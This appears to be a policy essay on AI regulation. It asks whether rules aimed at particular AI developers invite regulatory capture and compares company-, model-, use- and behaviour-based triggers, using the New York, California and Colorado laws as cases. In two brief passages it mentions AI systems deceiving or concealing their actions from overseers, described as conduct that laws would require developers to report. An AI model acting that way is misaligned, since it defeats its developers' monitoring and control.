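# Regulating AI developers or regulating AI behaviour: could rules aimed at particular companies lead to regulatory capture?

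## What AI rules can be aimed at, and what regulatory capture is

AI regulation consists of the statutes, official orders and agency rules that governments use to control how companies build artificial intelligence and how people use it. It is growing fast. In the United States, state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The bills range from rules on faked campaign videos to rules on biased decision-making software, and they also differ in whom they bind. Some cover only frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Others cover any employer, bank or hospital that uses AI for a certain purpose.

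Companies try to influence the rules that govern them, and social scientists call it regulatory capture when they succeed at the public's expense. One argument holds that the closer a rule comes to naming a company, the more likely that company is to end up shaping the rule or using it as protection from rivals. Judging this argument requires knowing which targets a legislature can choose and defining capture strictly enough to exclude cases that only resemble it.

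### Seven targets for one rule

Suppose a legislature wants early warning of serious AI incidents and decides to require a report within 72 hours. It can write that duty in at least seven ways, and each binds different people. Take three organisations. A giant developer earns $10 billion a year and trains its models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). This count, known as training compute, is the usual measure of the computation used to make a model. A start-up earns $10 million a year and has built a model that performs almost as well with far less computation. A hospital has trained no models, but its doctors use the giant's model to help diagnose patients.

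| Target | Who must report within 72 hours | Giant developer | Start-up | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named company | The giant, by name | Yes | No | No |
| Designated company | Companies that a regulator has put on a list | Yes, once listed | Only if listed | No |
| Class of companies | Any company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Yes | No | No |
| Model | The developer of any model whose training took over 10²⁶ operations | Yes | No | No |
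| Capability | The developer of any model that can find serious software flaws in a set test | Yes | Yes, if its model passes | No |
| Use | Anyone who uses AI to diagnose patients | Only if it offers diagnosis itself | Only if it offers diagnosis itself | Yes |
| Behaviour | Whoever built or runs a system that deceives its supervisors | Yes | Yes | Yes, for systems it runs |

A named-company rule states in its text which company it applies to. A rival of the same size with an equally capable model has no obligations under the rule, and if the named company falls behind, the legislature has to pass another law to cover the new leader.

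Under designation, the legislature sets criteria instead of naming companies in the statute, and an official decision then places particular companies on the regulated list. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, cites American banks with $250 billion or more in assets, which the law designates as "systemically important" and subjects to closer scrutiny by the Federal Reserve. The European Union similarly designates online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there. Its AI Act does something comparable for models, with a default threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training compute. The regulator may also weigh other evidence, such as test results or the number of business users, and a scientific panel can issue an alert about a model below the threshold. Criteria this flexible could cover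 the start-up, whereas a list based only on user numbers would miss it until its product became popular.

An entity-based rule covers any company with a stated feature, so it doesn't need a list of companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) favour such rules for frontier developers, and the $1 billion line in the table follows the sample wording in their paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. The choice of feature affects which companies are covered. A rule based on total revenue could cover a large hospital chain that was only experimenting with its own AI, but miss the start-up. Bommasani and colleagues warn of both errors. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build a hugely influential model, and add that even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by headcount.

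Model-based and capability-based rules both apply to the model rather than the company that made it. A model-based rule with a compute threshold exempts the start-up's model because it took little computation to train, which is a problem if the model is nearly as dangerous as the giant's. A capability-based rule would cover it, but nobody knows whether such a rule applies until the model has been built and tested, and the parties may disagree about the test.

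Use-based rules and behaviour rules are easy to confuse. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, uses impersonation to explain the difference. A use-based rule forbids people from directing an AI system to impersonate someone else. The system may keep the ability, and the person who uses it this way breaks the rule. A behaviour rule requires the system never to pose as a human, even if a user tells it to. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) also distinguishes harmful human uses of AI from harmful autonomous behaviour by AI systems.

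If the giant's model contributes to a doctor's dangerous misdiagnosis, the use-based draft of the 72-hour duty requires the hospital to report it, whoever built the model. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a similar duty for deployers, the organisations that turn models into products and services, and compare it with the reports that American law already requires on faulty medical devices. The behaviour draft covers a different event, such as a system concealing its actions from the people overseeing it. Courts can't fine a model, so a behaviour rule still needs a person or company to answer for the system. The behaviour draft in the table names both the builder and the operator, so it applies to all three organisations. A drafter could instead put the whole duty on the builder and leave the hospital with none.

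### Trigger and substance

All seven drafts impose the same duty and differ only in their trigger, the part of a law that decides who it covers. The substance is what the law requires of those it covers. A law's trigger and substance can have different kinds of target. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a statute that covers any company that has trained one sufficiently large model, but regulates the company's conduct as a whole, including its defences against sabotage by its own staff. A law can also combine triggers, so that it covers only companies that meet two tests, or any company that meets either one.

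New York has enacted an incident-reporting duty that shows the mixture. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bases the duty on the model, applying it to any developer whose model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning. The developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a legal alert.

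A second threshold, revenue above $500 million in the previous year, adds heavier duties. Companies above it must publish a safety framework, file a disclosure statement with the state and pay a share of the cost of administering the Act. Only these companies face civil penalties for failing to report an incident. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that developers above the compute threshold must report incidents regardless of revenue. California's equivalent, SB 53, uses the same two thresholds and, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, gives any frontier developer 15 days to report.

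New York's duty binds only the giant among the three organisations in the example. The start-up's model falls below the compute line. The hospital is not covered because companies that only use other developers' models, or build applications on them, do not count as frontier developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The Act lets the public submit reports, so the hospital may still send one, but it doesn't have to.

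The definition of a "critical safety incident" narrows the duty further. An ordinary misdiagnosis would not qualify. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a contribution to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers theft of a model, or loss of control over one, that leads to death or bodily injury. Finally, it covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. So a law triggered by training compute also contains a rule about what an AI system does.

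### Thresholds

Most triggers contain a threshold, which Bommasani and colleagues define as a simple decision rule that compares a measured quantity with a fixed value and puts organisations above that value under more scrutiny than those below it. They sort the thresholds that could apply to AI developers into four kinds and give a parallel from another field for each.

Developer-level thresholds are based on characteristics of the organisation. American workplace-safety rules, for example, exempt firms with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury records. Cost-level thresholds are based on the resources used to make a model, much as a clean-air programme requires permits from plants that emit more than a set tonnage of pollutants. Model-level thresholds are based on properties of the finished model, much as the law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million.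 Impact-level thresholds are based on reach, like the European rule for platforms with at least 45 million users.

This sorting differs from the list of targets in how it classifies training compute, which can mislead. Bommasani and colleagues count training compute as a cost, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan treat it as a property of the model. Both refer to the same number, and in this report's terms a compute threshold makes a rule model-based.

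Bommasani and colleagues advise choosing a quantity that matches the law's purpose, then checking when it can be measured. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but can test capabilities only once the model exists and learn how widely it is used only after release. They also advise checking whether people agree on how to measure the quantity and whether outsiders can verify it. An earlier New York rule on AI let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and widespread non-compliance followed. For these reasons, they advise against customary measures of company size and would use training compute, if at all, as an easy first filter. They find tests of risk and measures of impact more promising, but not yet fully workable.

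Companies can also lobby over each of these choices. A company that wants to avoid the 72-hour duty can argue for a higher number in the trigger or a narrower definition of "incident" in the substance, and either change would be enough.

### What counts as capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Companies may influence policymakers directly, through lobbying, donations or jobs for former officials. They may also do so through the information they provide. For example, a legislature without its own engineers will probably rely on the companies' engineers to define what counts as an incident. Companies can also influence policymakers indirectly, through academics, think tanks or the press.

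Lobbying does not meet the first condition when the result serves the public. Suppose hospitals persuade the legislature to start the 72 hours when staff recognise an incident, because starting earlier would produce hasty and useless reports. Industry has then influenced the law and improved it. Wei and colleagues regard some such participation as unavoidable and even desirable, especially in a field where companies hold much of the expertise.

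Entrenchment is the protection of established companies, or incumbents, from rivals, and it can happen without any lobbying. If the monitoring needed to meet the 72-hour deadline costs $2 million a year, that is 0.02 per cent of the giant's revenue and a fifth of the start-up's. If the start-up closes, the giant has gained from a law it did not ask for. Curl and Rozenshtein describe the same effect in testing requirements, which can concentrate a market because large companies absorb the cost more easily. Entrenchment becomes capture only if the incumbents' influence produced the burden and the public is worse off for it. The distinction affects the remedy, since limits on lobbying would not reduce a cost that takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue.

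An official might show favouritism by leaving a political ally off the list of designated companies, or retaliate by adding a company because its chief executive had criticised the president. A rule that lets officials pick out single companies makes both abuses easier, but neither results from industry influence unless a rival company persuaded the official to do it.

Capture can make a rule stricter or weaker. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, incumbents welcome strict rules because these keep newcomers out. The giant might, for instance, press for every 72-hour report to include an outside audit that the start-up cannot afford. Later scholars added the opposite case, in which industry obtains a rule too weak to protect anyone. The giant might get the compute line raised until no existing model crosses it, or leave the text alone and ensure that the office receiving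 the reports never acts on them. Wei and colleagues count both cases as capture, whether the distortion is in the law's wording, its enforcement or the regulator's structure.

"The public interest" is the hardest part of the definition to apply. Wei and colleagues' interviews with policy experts produced 14 different goals for AI regulation, including preventing harm, encouraging innovation and keeping markets competitive. Someone who cares most about safety could see a light reporting duty as capture, while someone who cares most about new entrants could see it as sensible. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to name the public aim that suffered and show that industry influence was the cause. It isn't enough to show that a company supported a rule or profited from it.

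Curl and Rozenshtein observe that a concentrated industry is easier to regulate because officials have fewer firms to watch. They also cite the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that concentrated industries gain outsized lobbying power and capture their regulators. Applying a rule to more companies brings in more interests that might check one another, but also hospitals and small firms that may have little to do with the danger. A rule aimed only at a giant company leaves start-ups' models unwatched. The competing positions on AI regulation differ on which target leaves the least room for capture while still covering the risk.

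## The argument that rules for one company invite capture

The case against rules that name a company rests on theories that economists developed to explain rules on railways, trucks and oil imports. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. His claim is about regulation in general, so it gives no reason to think that a rule for one company is more prone to capture than a rule for many.

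The case against naming companies therefore has to be that rules that name them are more prone to capture than other rules. Later writers have moved Stigler's theory towards treating capture as a matter of degree. A critique on ProMarket, a website about competition and regulation, lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a less absolute version of the theory, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022).

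So take the 72-hour reporting duty again, keep its substance the same, and change only the number of companies it binds. The argument is that the risk of capture rises as this number falls, and is highest when the duty binds the giant developer alone. It has five premises:

1. A company that is alone under a rule keeps the whole gain from changing it, so it lobbies where one company among many would not.
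2. Its regulator has no second company to compare it with and depends on it for information.
3. The regulator's budget, reputation and staff careers become tied to the company.
4. The regulator and the company bargain over the rule's terms case by case, and the company's official status becomes an asset.
5. Voters, rivals and legislators do not push back hard enough to cancel these effects.

If all five premises hold, the giant is more likely to shape the rule, or use it for protection, than it would be as one company among many. Premises 1 to 4 describe separate mechanisms, so the argument can still hold if one or two of them are false, but it fails if premise 5 is false.

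### Premise 1: one company keeps the whole gain

A looser reporting rule benefits every company it binds, including those that did nothing to get it. Mancur Olson called this kind of benefit a collective good in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and argued that a member of a group will pay for one alone if its own share of the gain is worth more than the whole cost. A company will therefore lobby alone if *s* × *B* > *c*, where *s* is its share of the gain, *B* is the total gain to all the companies and *c* is the cost of the lobbying campaign.

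Suppose a looser duty is worth $50 million in total and the campaign for it costs $10 million. If the duty binds ten equal companies, each would gain $5 million, so none of them will spend $10 million to get it. If it binds only the giant, the giant gains all $50 million, or $40 million after paying for the campaign. The giant would also spend another $10 million on lobbying if that added $20 million to the total gain. A company with a 40 per cent share would not, because it would receive only $8 million of the increase.

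Olson expected groups with unequal members to act more readily than groups of equals. If one of the ten companies stood to get 40 per cent of the first $50 million, it would gain $20 million and pay for the campaign by itself, and the other nine would benefit without paying. In a group of four equals, each would gain $12.5 million, which is also enough for one to pay for the campaign alone. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a rule for all of them already gives at least one a reason to lobby. Naming a single company increases lobbying, but this difference is smaller than the one between a rule for a few developers and a rule for every hospital that uses AI.

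Large groups can also share the cost. If ten companies pay $1 million each through a trade association, each comes out $4 million ahead, but a company that refuses to pay still gets its $5 million. Stigler took from Olson the idea that compact groups organise better, as ProMarket (2021) recounts, but he admitted that economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave. He only conjectured that concentrated industries can put more into lobbying, and his evidence was thin. He found that American states tended to start licensing 11 occupations, from barbers to vets, earlier where more of the members worked in big cities, which makes them cheaper to organise, but more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant.

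The calculation also depends on the $50 million being a fixed total, however many companies share it. A fixed subsidy works this way, but relief from a duty does not. If a looser deadline saves each company $50 million, adding a tenth company does not reduce what the other nine save, and any of them would gain enough to lobby alone. Naming the giant then increases the risk of capture only if a company lobbies more effectively when the rule applies to it alone.

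*Lobbying and uniform disclosure regulation* (Friedman and Heinle, 2016) gives a reason to think that rules for one company invite capture. In its mathematical model, insiders at two firms want weaker disclosure rules so that they can divert money from investors. If the regulator sets a separate rule for each firm, an insider's lobbying loosens the rule for her own firm. If the regulator has to set one rule for both, it responds to their combined lobbying, so each insider gains less from her own lobbying and more from the other's. Each then relies on the other to lobby, and both lobby less. Friedman and Heinle note that Rodrik made a similar point about trade in 1986, when he preferred tariffs for a whole industry to subsidies for single firms.

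A rule common to all firms fits badly, though, when the firms differ. Friedman and Heinle find that a common rule is better for society only if the firms are similar enough or lobbying does enough harm. They were studying accounting, but the same trade-off arises with AI. If the giant is the only developer with a dangerous model, a rule written for the average of ten developers would be too weak for the giant and too strict for the rest.

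### Premise 2: the regulator has no second company to compare

A regulator usually knows less than the company it oversees, and comparing that company with a second one narrows the gap. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) argued that a regulated monopoly has little reason to cut its costs, and proposed basing the price each firm receives on the costs of identical firms. Suppose two water companies spend $10 per customer and a third spends $14. The regulator lets the third company charge $10, so the company has to absorb the other $4. If it cuts its spending to $9, it keeps the extra dollar. Shleifer compared this to the way Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, pays hospitals according to the patient's diagnosis.

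Comparing developers would help with safety in the same way. Suppose the giant tells its regulator that a proper investigation takes ten days, so nobody could report within 72 hours. If three other developers under the same duty report within two days, the regulator can reject the excuse. If the duty applies only to the giant, the regulator needs its own engineers to check the claim or has to take the giant's word.

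Comparing a company with others doesn't always help the regulator. Shleifer's method requires firms that are identical or that differ in ways the regulator can observe, and the most advanced developer may have no close match. Firms can also collude to defeat the comparison. Chong and Huet (2006), in *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*, find that collusion is harder to sustain when the regulator rewards a firm for telling the truth. Without such a reward, four developers might all agree to say "ten days", and the regulator would learn almost nothing more from four than from one. Sobel (1999), in *A Reexamination of Yardstick Competition*, adds that comparisons can discourage worthwhile investment, and that a regulator may sometimes do better with less information.

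*Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* explains another problem for regulators, the "ratchet effect". A firm that reveals low costs can expect tougher demands later, so it has a reason to hide its costs. If a large AI developer reports its first incident within a day, the regulator may set a 24-hour deadline the next year.

The main weakness in this premise is that a regulator can monitor companies the rule does not bind. A statute could require only the named company to report and still let the regulator demand information from its rivals. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes common measures for all frontier developers, with stricter safeguards for those designated as systemically important. One measure counts the hours experts spend trying to make a model misbehave. An hour counts in full if the tester is independent and can inspect the model's internals, but a fifth as much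 if the tester can only send the model questions. Mehta calls these weights placeholders, and wants to use the figures to spot dangers building up across the industry. The same figures would also show a regulator if one company tested far less than its peers. Naming one company in a rule would prevent that comparison only if the law also limited the regulator to information about that company.

### Premise 3: the regulator comes to depend on the company

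A forty-person office created to supervise only one large AI company would have no work if that company moved abroad or went bankrupt. A scandal at the company would also be a failure of the office, so its staff might prefer to play problems down. They would spend years learning the company's systems, and the company would probably pay more for that knowledge than any other employer. If the office were funded by fees, as New York's AI law partly provides for its own administration, the company would pay all of them.

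Bruce Yandle was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection and competition agency, when he wrote *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), and had earlier reviewed draft regulations for the government. He had once believed that regulators imposed wasteful rules because they didn't understand economics. He came to think that they were limiting their own risks, such as making mistakes or angering legislators with an affected industry in their district. He cited a study by Faith, Leavens and Tollison, which found that the FTC was less likely to act against firms based in the districts of congressmen on its oversight committees. Rules for a single named company could create similar pressure, because the company's headquarters would be in some legislator's district.

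Career incentives can also push officials the other way. Yandle observed that if lawyers and economists can raise their lifetime earnings by bringing enforcement cases, they will tend to bring them. A young lawyer at an agency that regulates one giant company might build her reputation by suing that company.

The most quoted evidence for this premise is a letter from 1892. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railway regulator. The older such a commission gets, he wrote, the more it will take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that the letter shows only what one interested observer predicted, not how the commission behaved. They are equally cautious about regulators later taking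 jobs in the industry, which they consider grounds for suspicion but far from proof.

Olney's letter also concerned a regulator that oversaw a whole industry. Regulators seem to become dependent on the companies they oversee when they have no other work, and the wording of a rule's trigger doesn't determine whether they do. A state attorney general who enforces a rule on one large company also prosecutes fraud and pollution, and would keep her budget if that company disappeared. A specialised agency for all frontier developers might depend heavily on the three or four largest. The economist Gary Becker made this kind of charge about the regulation of just two mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

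### Premise 4: terms become negotiable and status becomes an asset

An official who applies a rule to fifty companies can't easily renegotiate it with each. If she gives one company an extra week to report, the other 49 will ask for the same. If the rule covers only one large company, she can settle the meaning of every unclear phrase in private, such as what counts as an incident or when the 72-hour reporting period begins, and no other company can claim equal treatment. Yandle thought regulators like simple, uniform rules because they are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. This preference gives the public some protection, but regulators have much less reason for it when a rule applies to only one company.

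Yet a uniform rule can favour one group without naming it. Yandle's example is Magna Carta, the English charter of 1215, which required all cloth woven in the realm to have the same dimensions as the London weavers' cloth. In the same way, a safety rule for all developers could copy the giant company's internal procedures. The company would then have done its bargaining before the law passed. A legislature that names the company can also write the deadline and definitions into the statute, which leaves officials little to bargain over.

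Official supervision can benefit the company being supervised. Olney liked the railway commission because it satisfied "the popular clamor" for supervision while the supervision was almost entirely nominal. Carpenter and Moss call this benefit a "bulwark of legitimacy", since an industry under attack can point its critics to the regulator. The giant could tell hospitals that it is the only developer whose incidents the state reviews. But this benefit outweighs the burden of the duty only under certain conditions, and without them the idea of sheltering behind the rule faces a serious objection.

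### How a burden can turn into protection

A duty that applies only to one large company should help its rivals. If monitoring costs $2 million a year, the large company has to pay for it and a start-up doesn't. Stigler accepted that some regulation clearly hurts the industry it covers, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but he thought such cases were exceptional.

Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists" describes two groups that support laws closing bars on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the laws because bars are their competitors. Baptists support them on moral grounds, which gives the laws a respectable justification. The bootleggers profit because the laws restrict their competitors, so a law that names a dominant company puts its rivals, rather than the company itself, in the bootleggers' position.

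Stigler found a case of rivals profiting in this way. By the early 1930s, American railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks, and every state limited truck weights. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one. Across the country, states set looser limits where the average rail journey was longer and trucks threatened the railways less. If rivals shaped a rule on the giant in the same way, special interests would have captured the rule, but the giant would be the victim. The rule would protect the giant only if something turned the burden into an advantage.

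This can happen if the legislature names only the giant at first and extends the duty to every other developer, say, three years later. By then the giant has built its monitoring system, and officials treat that system as the normal way to comply. The start-up now has to spend the same $2 million, a fifth of its revenue. The economist Kip Viscusi offered a similar explanation for why American limits on cotton dust in factories had remained stable. Once the large firms had complied, he wrote, they stopped asking for changes, presumably because the cost of complying kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, public support or the general difficulty of changing American law could explain this equally well. In the AI case, the giant's protection from competition would come from extending the duty, so the legislature could prevent it by covering only developers whose models pose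 a similar danger.

The giant can also gain if it receives something in exchange. Stigler listed four things that industries want from the state: money, control over the entry of rivals, measures against substitute products, and help with fixing prices. The American aviation regulator, for example, protected existing airlines by allowing no new major carrier between 1938 and the time he wrote. He thought that industries usually prefer control over entry to cash, because new firms would claim a share of any subsidy, except where the state can limit the list of beneficiaries. A law that names one company limits the list in this way. If the giant accepts monitoring that costs $2 million and gets an exclusive contract worth $30 million in profit, it comes out $28 million ahead. A legal immunity that its rivals could not obtain would also make the monitoring worth accepting.

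Finally, approval may become a mark of trust. If hospitals believe that supervision makes the giant's models safer, they may choose them over a rival's equally good model. The giant profits from the duty if the extra sales earn it more than $2 million a year. It gains this advantage only if customers care about the supervision and rivals can't get it. A law that let any developer volunteer for the same review would weaken the advantage, although a small firm might not be able to afford the review. Drug approval shows that a mark of trust can be useful and still limit competition. Conversable Economist reports Peltzman's view that regulation may improve health on balance, while large drug companies bear the cost of approval far more easily than small ones.

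If none of these things happens, the rule remains a burden on the giant and doesn't protect it from rivals. But the giant still has a strong reason to weaken the rule, and Carpenter and Moss call this kind of capture "corrosive". The objection therefore defeats only half of the argument, because the giant still wants to get rid of the burden even if its rivals gain from it.

### Premise 5: nobody pushes back hard enough

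Stigler attributed the success of industry lobbying partly to voters' ignorance. If a policy costs each voter only a few dollars, learning about it isn't worth the effort. Naming a famous company makes learning about it easier, because a journalist can follow one rule and one company, and voters will understand "the state let the giant off" more quickly than a change to the definition of a covered model. Publicity protects best against capture while the legislature is debating. Two years later, few people will notice a guidance note that changes when a 72-hour deadline starts to run.

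Rivals have stronger reasons to keep watching. Stigler found that an organised opponent can delay regulation. Of the 11 occupations he studied, only vets had a well-defined set of customers, who were livestock farmers. States with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed vets later. The giant's rivals are better organised than the farmers were. They are few and rich, they know the technology, and an exclusive contract for the giant would cost them a great deal. By Olson's calculation, each rival therefore has a reason to fight the contract, just as the giant has a reason to ask for it.

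A regulated company's rivals will not always be on the public's side. A rival that expects to stay outside the rule wants it to be as strict as possible, even where strictness does nothing for safety, while one that expects to come under it next year may help the regulated company weaken it. Rivals are therefore more reliable when they oppose special privileges than when they argue about how strict the rule should be.

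Safety campaigners might fill this gap. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sees them as Yandle's Baptists, sincere people whose warnings help large AI companies justify rules that raise their rivals' costs. That account fits a general rule better than one that covers only the giant, because the narrower rule raises the giant's own costs. Campaigners who fought to have the giant named would also have reason to complain if its duty became a formality. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude". It explains how two groups can want the same law, but their agreement doesn't show that either group shaped the law or that it harmed the public.

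### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss set a high standard for alleging capture. The accuser must give an account of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong, and show that the industry deliberately tried to move policy away from that interest and towards its own. The accuser must also show that these efforts were effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

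Suppose a regulator extends one company's deadline for reports from 72 hours to ten days after a series of meetings with that company. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that early reports had prevented harm, for example by allowing other companies to fix the same flaw after a warning on the third day. She would also need records showing that the company asked for the change and that its pressure worked. If officials extended the deadline because the early reports were full of errors, there was no capture, even though the company saved money. Critics of rules that name one company tend to overlook that these rules make capture easier to investigate, because only one company's letters and meetings need to be examined.

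Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or completely replaced. Under weak capture, industry influence has made the rule less useful, but the public still gains from it. They suspect that some weak capture is fairly common. If the giant's reports arrive after ten days but still reveal incidents that nobody else would have disclosed, it makes sense to keep the rule and restore the deadline. A critic who wants to rule out naming companies therefore has to show that the likely damage from capture exceeds the benefit of binding the company that poses the danger, and that a rule with a wider target would do better.

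## The case for rules on how AI is used and how it behaves

Critics of rules that name companies need to propose a better target. The broadest targets are how AI is used and how it behaves. Rules on each have different weaknesses, so they need to be considered separately.

### The argument for regulating use

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has made "regulate use, not development" the centre of its AI policy. It invests in AI start-ups, so it stands to gain from rules that leave developers alone. Perault (2025) explains the firm's reasoning in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*: "Governments have long regulated technology based on how it's used, not how it's made." The law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer, but it has no special regime for making hammers. American law likewise dealt with what people did on websites and put no duties on the internet's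 basic protocols.

Perault also argues that a complicated law about model development would give large companies another advantage over start-ups, because they can put dozens of lawyers to work on it and start-ups can't. He thinks such a law would do little for victims, since a criminal who uses AI to commit fraud is equally guilty regardless of what paperwork the developer filed.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur quoted in Willison (2024), makes a similar case. He argues that the maker of a model cannot prevent every harmful use, just as the maker of a web browser or a calculator cannot. If the law makes developers liable anyway, Howard expects that general-purpose tools will not be built "except by big businesses with well funded legal teams". He would instead regulate high-risk applications in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

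The IEEE Spectrum article *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, by deVadoss, also argues that the US Constitution's protection of free speech is an obstacle to controls on models themselves. But Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, count as speech at all.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) give a reason for regulating how AI is used that doesn't depend on anyone's commercial interest. People can adapt one general-purpose model to many tasks, so a rule about the model may not address the use that creates the risk. One hospital might use a giant developer's model to tidy up appointment letters while another uses the same model to read scans, and only the second could miss a tumour because of it.

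The hammer comparison has two weaknesses. The law holds manufacturers responsible for defective products, so if a hammer's head flies off in normal use, the maker is responsible as well as the carpenter. A hammer also does nothing until someone picks it up, whereas some AI systems can act without a person directing each step.

### Why a rule for everyone might resist capture

In the podcast *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, McCune and Perault describe how they think capture would happen. The ten biggest AI developers would each propose tests for their models, and a regulator would approve them. A start-up would then have to pass tests that its rivals designed. McCune calls this "how the regulatory capture game works".

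A law against fraud gives nobody that role. It defines fraud in the same way for a bank, a start-up and a giant company, and none of them has to submit a model for approval. Courts can enforce it, and they lack most of the ties that make a specialised regulator dependent on the companies it oversees. Unlike a regulator who settles the meaning of a phrase in a private meeting, a judge also hears from an opponent with a strong incentive to contradict the company, and she usually gives her reasons in public.

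A wide rule also lets officials compare one hospital's excuses with the record of 300 others. The incentive to lobby is harder to remove, because a large hospital chain may still gain enough from a looser duty to lobby for one on its own. Selective enforcement is another problem. In *Law Proofing the Future*, which defends general law over technology-specific statutes, Dickinson (2026) points out that no agency can pursue every violation and that politics can influence which ones it picks. A prosecutor can therefore use a law written for everyone to single out one unpopular company.

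### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado's experience shows how hard it is to turn this idea into a broad statute. In 2024 it became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. The Act covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in, important decisions about people. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care. It also required risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments, written studies of the harm a system might do.

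Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it took effect in February 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that legislators could not agree on changes in their regular 2025 session and only postponed the Act to June in a special session. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department then took part in a lawsuit against the Act, and a federal court stayed its enforcement in April 2026, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026). On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, so the 2024 Act never took effect.

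The new law applies to technology that processes personal data and produces outputs that "materially influence" decisions about individuals in education, work, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or essential government services. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, sets out the duties under the law.

Suppose a landlord buys software that scores people who apply for a flat. The developer must tell the landlord what the software is for, its known limits and the kinds of data used to train it. The landlord must notify applicants before using it. If he turns someone down, he has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's part in it, so the applicant has a way to find out if her score was based on the record of a bad tenant with the same name. She can correct wrong information about herself and ask for a person to reconsider. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts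 Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares this arrangement to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which gives Americans similar rights over their credit records.

Applicants cannot sue under the new law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, a company also gets 60 days to fix a violation, unless the violation was deliberate or repeated. Enforcement therefore depends on one official, who must watch every business in the state and has no particular tie to any of them.

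As of late November 2026, the law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), but enforcement may come later. LawFuel reports that the court's stay also covers the replacement and lasts until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the state finalises its detailed rules to make that request.

### The objection that use-based rules spread too far

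Ball and Ramakrishnan, who prefer regulating large developers, argue that use-based rules can burden far more people than rules on developers do. Their main example is Texas HB 1709, which legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025. Lawmakers in at least a dozen states have proposed the same basic framework.

HB 1709 would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to produce risk-management plans and impact assessments. The duty would have applied whenever a system made a decision that could have a "material impact" on someone's access to services such as banking and healthcare, or to opportunities such as a job. The word "decision" was a problem because it covered small choices on the way to the final one. If a company advertised a job on social media, for example, the platform's algorithm would select who saw the advertisement, which would affect who could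 apply. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, the company would plausibly have had to write an impact assessment for its use of social media. It might even have needed one for asking a chatbot to help draft the job description.

The bill did not pass, so no court tested that reading. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example also features a small business, though by their own account the bill exempted users that federal rules class as small. The example fits a supermarket chain better than a corner shop. A chain with thousands of vacancies would still have faced a great deal of paperwork over something harmless, and it might have stopped using AI or allowed only head office to approve it.

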